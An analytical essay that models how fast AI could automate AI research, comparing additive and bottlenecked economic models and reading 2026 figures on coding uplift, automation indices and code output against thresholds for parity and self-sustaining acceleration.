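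A single kind of work has more room to grow in this way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, a hundredfold rise would take less than seven months. Spending doesn't directly measure output, and the pace has to fall soon, because a year of it would multiply spending 4,096-fold. But AI research uses a small part of the world's computing power, so chip supply needn't limit growth there to 2.5-fold a year.

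### The value of extra copies

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and acknowledge that others might disagree. Twice as many AI researchers may not do twice as much useful research, since some of their work may be duplicated. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this duplication when they estimate technological progress, where multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes research only about 30 times as fast.

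That correction doesn't change the time to parity, because AI effort is measured in human workers, and extra human workers would get in each other's way too. Parity would take longer only if copies of one AI system duplicate each other's work more than people do. That is plausible, since copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If this reduced the growth rate of AI output by a quarter, parity would take 1.9 years instead of 1.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an opposing effect, since additional human researchers tend to be less able than the first ones, whereas additional copies of an AI system are as able as the original.

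Extra thinking is also less useful when experiments, equipment and physical labour don't grow with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science need little equipment, and that AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the most useful experiments. They also expect people to move into experimental work and robots to take over some of it later. These answers are reasonable for a decade after parity, but less convincing for an interval of one or two years, which leaves little time to retrain people or build robots.

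MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a more pessimistic assumption, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort then makes technology advance slightly more than ten times as fast. They concede that a century of progress in a decade no longer clearly follows, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

More immediately, extra copies may not be able to do the work at all. In November 2026, Epoch AI published the results of testing six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index. People can still use such systems with supervision, but then the amount of useful AI work depends on how many people are available to check it, and the number of copies can grow much faster than the number of checkers.

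## Two models of 2025 and 2026 in which human and AI work do not simply add

In the additive models, a unit of AI work is worth the same however much AI work there already is, so they leave out bottlenecks such as a shortage of people to check AI work. Two papers instead use functions in which a scarce input can limit how much the others contribute. That input is computing power for experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and human work on the tasks AI can't do in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

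### The same work at three elasticities

We can see how much the elasticity of substitution matters by combining one unit of human work with *a* units of AI work, with equal weights. When the elasticity is 1 or less, output is zero if either input is missing, so human-only output can't be the baseline for uplift. Instead, every row of the table sets uplift at *a* = 1 to 2, its value in the additive model.

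| Elasticity | Uplift | At a = 1 | At a = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (additive) | 1 + a | 2 | 101 | none |
| 1 | 2√a | 2 | 20 | none |
| 0.5 | 4a/(1 + a) | 2 | 3.96 | 4 |

Uplift is twice the arithmetic mean of 1 and *a* in the first row, twice the geometric mean in the second and twice the harmonic mean in the third. At *a* = 100, the additive model gives about 25 times as much output as the model with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI output grows tenfold a year, uplift rises from 2 to 10 in about 11 months in the additive model and 17 months at an elasticity of 1, but it never reaches 10 at an elasticity of 0.5.

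An elasticity of 0.5 fits work made up of steps that must follow one another. If two steps take an hour each, making one of them instantaneous only halves the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, thinks 0.5 is realistic for research in general. He cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about 0.5, though these come from differences between people on research teams, not from machines. He also notes that his computer can do a matrix calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at close to that rate.

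The normalisation matters as much as the elasticity. If the three formulas instead agree at the start of the interval, with an uplift of 1.01 at *a* = 0.01, they give uplifts of 2, 10 and 51 at parity, and all give 101 at *a* = 100. The low elasticities then produce faster growth because AI is the scarce input when *a* is small. This result makes no sense for work people can do well without AI, so the equal-weight formula is a poor guide below parity. Tadepalli's model avoids the problem by letting people do every task.

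### Research that needs experiments as well as labour

Whitfill and Wu do let AI replace researchers one for one. If H is the work of human researchers and A the work of AI researchers, total research labour is H + A. But research also needs computing power for experiments, which they call research compute. Writing Q for the quality of algorithms, C for research compute and E for research effort, their model is

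dQ/dt = δ × Q^φ × E^λ

E = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)(H + A)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ), and γ is the weight on compute. When φ is below 1, each proportional improvement takes more effort than the last. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The constant δ sets the overall speed. Better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, so A rises with Q, and the additional researchers improve the algorithms further.

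Whitfill and Wu ask when Q would grow explosively if AI could fully replace researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if algorithms became easier to improve as they got better. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

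Under Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for the returns to software research, much depends on the elasticity. If λ is 1, his estimate makes φ equal to 0.2. The first condition then holds, since 0.2 + 1 is above 1, and the third fails. The second holds only if compute has a weight below 0.2. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), put that weight at about two thirds, which reduces the effective returns by about two thirds.

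### Two estimates of the elasticity

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they do. The mix then depends on relative prices:

ln(C/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and firms respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use 380 times as much, σ is 2.58.

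The data are 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the company database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Some wages come from company accounts, and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each firm probably used. The only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every firm in every year.

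Their second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, so it falls if models grow faster than research budgets. The change adds a term, (1 − σ) × ln(training compute), to the equation.

| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
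| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. An elasticity can't be negative, so Whitfill and Wu interpret −0.10 as roughly zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

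The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, calculations became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Firms bought so many more calculations that staff took a shrinking share of research costs, as happens when inputs are good substitutes. Frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than calculations got cheaper. Staff therefore became cheaper relative to experiments, and when inputs are poor substitutes, the one that becomes relatively cheaper takes a smaller share of costs.

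Neither estimate is reliable. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The assumption also puts the same series on both sides of the equation. Once that series cancels out, the estimate near zero reflects only how headcounts moved with relative prices after allowing for training compute. The estimate from the compute version depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu say their checks give qualitatively similar results, but a different price calculation lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1.

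*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes the estimates as inconclusive. It cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Experiments therefore used nine times as much compute as training, whereas the earlier assumption was a third as much. The error wouldn't affect the estimates if the ratio had been constant, but nobody has shown that it was. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

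Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than elasticities from other industries suggest. If labour and compute currently matter equally and compute stays fixed, unlimited labour could make AI research at most twice as fast when the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and at most 32 times as fast when it is 0.83. Forethought considers a limit below tenfold implausible, because researchers with unlimited help could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. It therefore expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

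Forethought also gives a good argument that frontier experiments are not essential. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of frontier experiments the world could run fell. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

### What compute bottlenecks do to the interval

From 1% to parity, total research labour only doubles, so the elasticity makes little difference unless AI is much further ahead in AI research than in other work. In the next table, research effort enters the feedback equation for Davidson's one-dimensional model. The table assumes that hardware and human software research each contribute 1 per year to growth, that compute and labour have equal weights, and that AI does not change the supply of research compute. Research speed is 1 when people do all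 the research.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Research speed at a = 1 in AI research | At a = 100 | Years from 1% to parity, same ratio in all work | Years if AI leads 100-fold in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute not needed | 2 | 101 | 2.10 | 0.54 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 36 | 2.20 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 2.20 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.21 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

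If AI is no further ahead in AI research than elsewhere, the disagreement between 2.58 and zero changes the interval by about five weeks.

With a hundredfold lead, the same disagreement lengthens it from ten months to more than two years. One way to reach the half-year end of Davidson's range depends on such a lead, and it works only if research can speed up many times over without a matching increase in experiments.

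### Tasks only people can do

Tadepalli's model has no experiments, so all its computing power runs AI researchers. Progress depends on the share α of research tasks that AI can do. People can do every task, and the developer assigns people and AI systems wherever they add most. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

This arrangement gives an exact rule for when human and AI work add. Uplift is 1 + a as long as

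α ≥ a/(1 + a)

The right-hand side is AI's share of total output in the additive model. At parity it is 50%, so AI must be able to do at least half of all tasks. If AI can do 80% of tasks but supplies only half the work, people do some of those tasks too. Every task then gets the same amount of work, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI supply it.

If AI can do fewer tasks than this, all the people work on human-only tasks and still can't keep up. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the formula becomes

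uplift = [α^(1/σ) × a^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ)]^(1/ρ)

As AI output grows without limit, uplift approaches 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), the same maximum as in Davidson's task-based model. The next table uses an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Uplift at a = 0.1 | At a = 1 | At a = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 3.96 | 4 |
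| 90% | 1.1 | 2 | 55 | 100 |
| Additive model | 1.1 | 2 | 101 | none |

The 50% row matches the equal-weight formula at a = 1 and a = 100. But in this model people take over AI's tasks when AI is scarce, so uplift at a = 0.1 is 1.1 in every row.

### The efficiency and capability elasticities

Better technology helps in two ways in Tadepalli's model. It raises the amount of AI work from each unit of computing power, which Tadepalli calls efficiency, and it shrinks the share of tasks only people can do, which he calls capability. If Q is again the level of technology,

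efficiency = c × Q^η

human-only share = 1 − α = Q^(−μ)

The efficiency elasticity η is the percentage increase in the work each chip does when technology, Q, improves by 1%, and the capability elasticity μ is the percentage decrease in the human-only share. If both were 1, doubling Q would double the work each chip does and halve the human-only share, for example from 40% to 20%.

Technology improves as in Whitfill and Wu's model, with 1 − β in place of φ, so a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Tadepalli's main result is that progress can keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff only if two conditions hold together:

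λη/β > 1

λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

He calls the first quantity the efficiency returns and the second the capability returns. If efficiency returns are 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research brings 1.2 doublings in the work AI can do on the same chips. Capability returns are the number of doublings that each doubling of cumulative research brings in the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

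Efficiency alone isn't enough, because it only adds AI work on tasks AI can already do, while people still struggle with the rest. Capability alone isn't enough either, because the same amount of AI work has to cover more tasks. Human and AI researchers together can't produce more than H + A, however versatile the AI systems are.

### Tadepalli's calibration

Growth rates in this table are instantaneous rates per year.

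| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency at a fixed level of performance | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

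Efficiency returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. This is barely enough for acceleration.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from how long tasks take. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that AI completes half the time. This task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The tail index measures how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. With a tail index of 1.31, each doubling of the task length AI can manage automates about 60% of the work that still requires humans. After adjusting for the share of progress that comes from software, capability returns are 3.45.

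This part of the calibration is probably too optimistic. The tail index comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research and can be scored automatically. Tadepalli's best guesses, including growth in computing power, imply that the human-only share of research falls by about 92% a year. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's test on its staff's work, which all six models failed.

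The efficiency estimate is uncertain for a different reason. It combines four sources whose growth rates range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and the highest comes from the falling price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Used alone, the lowest rate would give efficiency returns of about 0.1, and the highest about 1.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also notes that some software gains, such as those from the transformer, depended on growing compute. Estimates from years of rapid hardware growth may therefore overstate what software can achieve on fixed hardware.

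Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on how he chose the ranges. The simulations also show that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than learning all the other inputs together.

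Each paper leaves out the other's bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do everything a researcher does, while Tadepalli ignores the need for experiments. An explosion would be less likely in a model with both bottlenecks than in Tadepalli's simulations.

### More systems and better systems

In a one-dimensional model, enough copies of a worse system can match a better one. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

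His own model keeps part of this assumption. It treats higher quality and lower cost as interchangeable forms of efficiency within a task that AI can already do. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. But in the model, adding copies of an AI cannot make up for its inability to do a new task.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline, in which the copies multiply but never improve, therefore gives very different results in Tadepalli's model. If AI can do half of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, growth after parity can raise uplift from 2 to at most 4. Conversely, if *a* stays at 0.01, uplift stays at 1.01 even as AI goes from being able to do 1% of tasks to nearly all of them.

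Jones reaches a similar conclusion for research in general, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that machines initially account for a third of research spending. Making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do would speed up research only 2.25-fold. For a tenfold speed-up, machines would have to take over about half of the tasks people do now.

Estimates of AI output based on prices or numbers of copies measure efficiency, so they don't show how fast uplift grows unless the range of tasks AI can do keeps up with efficiency.

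### When adding is a fair approximation

Under Tadepalli's rule, the additive model is exact if AI can do a large enough share of tasks: 1% at the start of the interval, 9% at a = 0.1, and half at parity. Avoiding a bottleneck beyond parity requires 90% at a = 9 and 99% at a = 100. The additive model is therefore much safer for the rise from 1% to parity than for later growth.

The approximation starts to fail before parity if AI gets cheaper faster than it gets more versatile. Suppose AI output grows tenfold a year, the elasticity is 0.5 and AI can do only 30% of tasks. Uplift then reaches 2 when *a* is 9, about three years after the 1% mark instead of two. If AI can do less than 29% of tasks, uplift never reaches 2.

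Only tasks that AI can do without human help count towards these percentages. If a person has to check every result, the checking is a human-only task, even if AI does everything else. Like Davidson's uplift formula, the rule assumes people can move freely between tasks, which is easier within an AI company than across an economy.

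## The figures of 2026 read through the model

In 2026, AI companies and forecasters published several figures from which we can estimate the AI-to-human ratio *a* in AI research. Taken literally, they imply values of *a* from 0.04, soon after the start of the interval, to 7, well past parity. They differ because some measure how much faster people work with AI, some measure how much of the work AI does, and some measure how much code is produced.

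### Coding uplift

The August 2026 forecast update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, comes closest to estimating *a* directly. It forecasts coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If AI and human output combine additively, uplift is 1 + *a*, so uplift minus 1 is *a*.

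Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's three forecasters, gives a median estimate of five months for the doubling time. The 6.64 doublings from 1% to parity would then take 33 months. Doubling every five months is 5.3-fold growth a year, about the same as the rate implied by the falling cost of correct answers on the AIME maths problems.

His median for present uplift is 2, which means AI has just reached parity in coding. Counting back 33 months puts the 1% mark in November 2023. On the same curve, uplift would have been 1.08 in February 2025 and 1.22 in September 2025. Both values are plausible. A METR trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and Anthropic staff surveyed about a model released that September reported a median uplift of 1.25.

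Other estimates of present uplift vary widely. The last column of this table assumes that *a* doubles every five months.

| Estimate | Uplift | a | Distance from parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR study, low figure | 1.04 | 0.04 | 23 months before |
| METR study, high figure | 1.2 | 0.2 | 12 months before |
| Ryan Greenblatt, all AI research labour | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3 months before |
| Kokotajlo, coding | 2 | 1 | at parity |
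| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 3 | 8 months after |

METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his estimate privately. It covers all AI research labour, where uplift is presumably lower than in coding alone.

### How fast uplift is growing

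The evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. That takes *a* from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's model capabilities. The AI Futures Project adjusts for this by dating the model to when the trend would have reached its level, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

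Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is longer still because he partly defers to Greenblatt and to his colleague Eli Lifland, who both have the impression that uplift is growing more slowly. Going from 1% to parity would take 13 months at a doubling time of two months and 23 months at three and a half.

Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless they exaggerate more than they used to. That is true if they overstate *a* by a constant factor, but small errors in the first survey can change the doubling time a lot. If uplift was really 1.1 in that survey and 4 in the second, *a* rose 30-fold and doubled every six weeks. If the first figure was right and the second should have been 2, *a* rose only fourfold and doubled every three and a half months.

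The two surveys also differ in that the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while the second is a geometric mean. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses a February risk report from Anthropic, cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Five months is therefore an informed judgement, and the data would equally support three or four.

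Revenue gives a rough check. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, and the AI Futures Project expects growth at the leading company to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. If AI output grew five- to sevenfold a year, it would go from 1% to parity in 2.4 to 2.9 years, close to Kokotajlo's 33 months. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so the agreement may be partly luck. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

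### From parity to a company without engineers

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is nearly Cotra's test of parity, applied to one occupation. If human and AI work added together, a company would be indifferent between losing its engineers and losing AI at an uplift of 2.

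Kokotajlo instead puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, and the group's full model has a median of 32. His parameters therefore imply that human and AI coding don't simply add, because people still do something that more AI work can't replace. A company whose engineers already work twice as fast is thus still far from being able to do without them. Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 takes another 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his rate.

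A reader of the update questioned whether any uplift threshold could be right. Even a very large speed-up of human coders produces nothing if there are no human coders, so the reader argued that evidence that AI can code without people should count for more than evidence about how much it helps them. The objection is sound for Cotra's kind of parity but weaker for the rise from 1% to an uplift of 2, since people are present throughout that rise.

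Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, suggests that uplift might grow more slowly from here if AI systems become more skilled without becoming more trustworthy, because people would have to spend more of their time checking the systems' work. The trend already includes some of this effect, since untrustworthy work has held uplift down so far, but the effect would matter more as skill stopped being the main limit.

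The August figures may already be out of date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes a newer update in which the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines after METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. He says he disagrees with the group, and thinks there is slightly less than a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027.

### The share of research that AI leads

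A second piece of evidence appears to show much faster growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an R&D Automation Index. The share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

If this were AI's share of total output, which equals a/(1 + a), then *a* would have risen from at most 0.01 to 0.35 in six months. That is at least 5.1 doublings, or one about every five weeks. At that rate, AI would reach parity less than two months later, and growing from 1% to parity would take about eight months in all, close to the fast end of Davidson's range.

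However, the index measures AI's involvement in tasks, not its output. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no work at AL5.

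A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches AL4, and a slight increase in AI's part can be enough to move it there from AL3. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, so AI contributed to most of the work it didn't lead. Suppose that AI supplies 80% of the output on tasks it leads, 40% where it collaborates and 10% elsewhere. Suppose also that it collaborated on 60% of the work in February, a figure made up for this example. AI's share of output would then have risen from about 29% in February to 47% in August, which is little more than one doubling of *a* instead of five.

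The index is more like the share of tasks automated in the models of Davidson and Tadepalli than like *a*. With 26% of tasks automated, Davidson's formula gives an uplift of at least 1.35. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, uplift can't exceed 1.83, however much AI work there is. Human supervision would lower these figures, and AI's help with the other tasks would raise them. Both figures are closer to Greenblatt's 1.7 than to the survey's 4.

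There is also a problem with the rating. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. A task's rating could change because staff described it differently or because the rating models had changed. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements and to let independent evaluators check them. If the index followed the simple reading, it would reach about 53% in October and 79% in December.

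Anthropic also said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That is more than three times the whole human workforce in frontier AI research. But nobody claims that each agent is worth one researcher, and an agent may spend its time on work that a person would have skipped.

### Whether AI has made progress faster

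If AI were doing a large part of AI research, we would expect new systems to improve faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This is strong evidence against the highest readings of *a*, but not against parity.

Suppose that hardware and human software research each contribute 1 per year to growth in the one-dimensional equation. For the total to double from 2 to 4, software research must become three times as fast as people alone could make it. This requires an *a* of 2 if research depends only on labour, or 8 if it also depends on computing power for experiments, with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. AI could therefore be well past parity in AI research without doubling the pace of progress.

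Evidence published after September points to a larger effect. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace of progress could now be twice that of 2024 and 2025. In a report on the company, quoted by Noahpinion in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

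If both statements are right, AI adds 1.6 per year to growth in the example above. Software research then runs at 2.6 times its human-only speed, so *a* is 1.6 if research needs only labour and 5.8 if computing power matters as much as labour. On this reading, AI passed parity in Anthropic's research some time ago.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has reached parity in AI research anywhere, but it is not strong. Anthropic says only that the pace "could be" twice as fast, and METR describes its 80% as a guess. The capability measure is Anthropic's own, much of the data is private, and the result covers one company. A burst of progress can also have other causes, such as a new training method whose gains will run out.

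Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. As signs of acceleration, he looked for an upward bend in benchmark results and rising prices for computing power. If algorithms improved quickly while the supply of chips grew slowly, each chip could do more valuable work and companies would pay more to rent it.

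### Code written and software released

Many of the figures that companies publish measure code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. If AI's share of output were 80%, *a* would be 4. Merged code per engineer was also about eight times as high as in 2024, and an uplift of 8 would put *a* at 7.

If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and write a fifth of it themselves, they now write 1.6 times as many lines by hand, on top of directing and checking Claude. That would be odd. More likely, a line of code now represents less work. Generated code may be longer, and people may merge changes they would once have considered not worth making.

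The same people also have to review more code. The Decoder notes that human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If engineers used to spend three hours writing code for every hour of review, generating the code instantly would speed them up fourfold at most, and less if generated code takes longer to review.

Epoch AI tried to measure work in human effort instead of lines of code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than an estimated 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier.

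The unit is almost the same as worker-equivalents in a one-dimensional model, but Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something simpler, and a long contribution isn't necessarily valuable. The published shares also cover only the busiest days, so they don't give an average uplift.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both activity and results, and found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If *a* is uplift minus 1, it is 1.8 for coding activity, already past parity, and 0.3 for releases. Going from 0.3 to parity would take 1.7 more doublings, or almost nine months at Kokotajlo's rate. Releases are closer to the model's definition of output, although a release can contain more or better software than before.

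Spending on AI has risen faster than any of these. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising twelvefold in under five months, from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. Spending stayed level into July and then climbed steeply. Willison guesses that the climb began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure the input to the researchers' work rather than its output.

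OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The rise from 1% to parity is also 100-fold, but OpenAI's share must have started below 1%, and the company didn't report the final share.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the 2026 figures to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs if

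(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, like those in Tadepalli's model. They get a value of 1 for the return to research by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

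Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If uplift had since risen to 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, it would have grown by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have required an uplift of about 9. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported 4 is very likely too high and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

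In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The highest estimate the paper cites is tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with research inputs still tripling, would give a return to research of 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the estimated 9%. Using the paper's figure for large-scale training, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to 18%.

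The paper also shows how to use spending to estimate the gain in research effort. If companies buy the best mix of inputs, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number that measures the value of better AI relative to more AI. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so reaching the 15% threshold would require running AI to account for at least half of research spending. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small.

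We can link the threshold to *a*. Suppose research labour is 1 + a times what people provide, and *a* grows at a rate of g per year while the index rises by 15 points. Each point then raises research labour by approximately

(g/15) × a/(1 + a)

The second factor is AI's share of the work, so the gain per point is small when AI does little and levels off when AI does nearly everything.

| Doubling time of a | Gain per point at parity | a needed for a 15% threshold | a needed for a 7% threshold |
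|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6% | never reached | 2 |
| 3.5 months | 8% | 34 | 0.9 |

With the paper's central figures, AI would pass parity with human output well before the feedback could sustain itself, if it ever could. The threshold for self-sustaining feedback falls to about parity only if algorithmic progress and growth in uplift are both fast.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow or brief. AI may become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each attempt, without improving equally at other work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip-level code that already achieves half the theoretical maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double the code's speed. If AI helps with only one of two processes that training needs, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because of the other. So a high *a* in easily tested parts of AI research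 may overstate *a* for the whole.

### Naam's critique

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the shortfall at less than a factor of two.

Most of this difference disappears if labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises total research effort by only 59%. The gain per index point is then about 3%, which is roughly five times too small, or about 11 times too small with Kokotajlo's uplift of 2. Naam's range is therefore reasonable on today's estimates of uplift, and the 9% is better treated as a maximum than a best guess.

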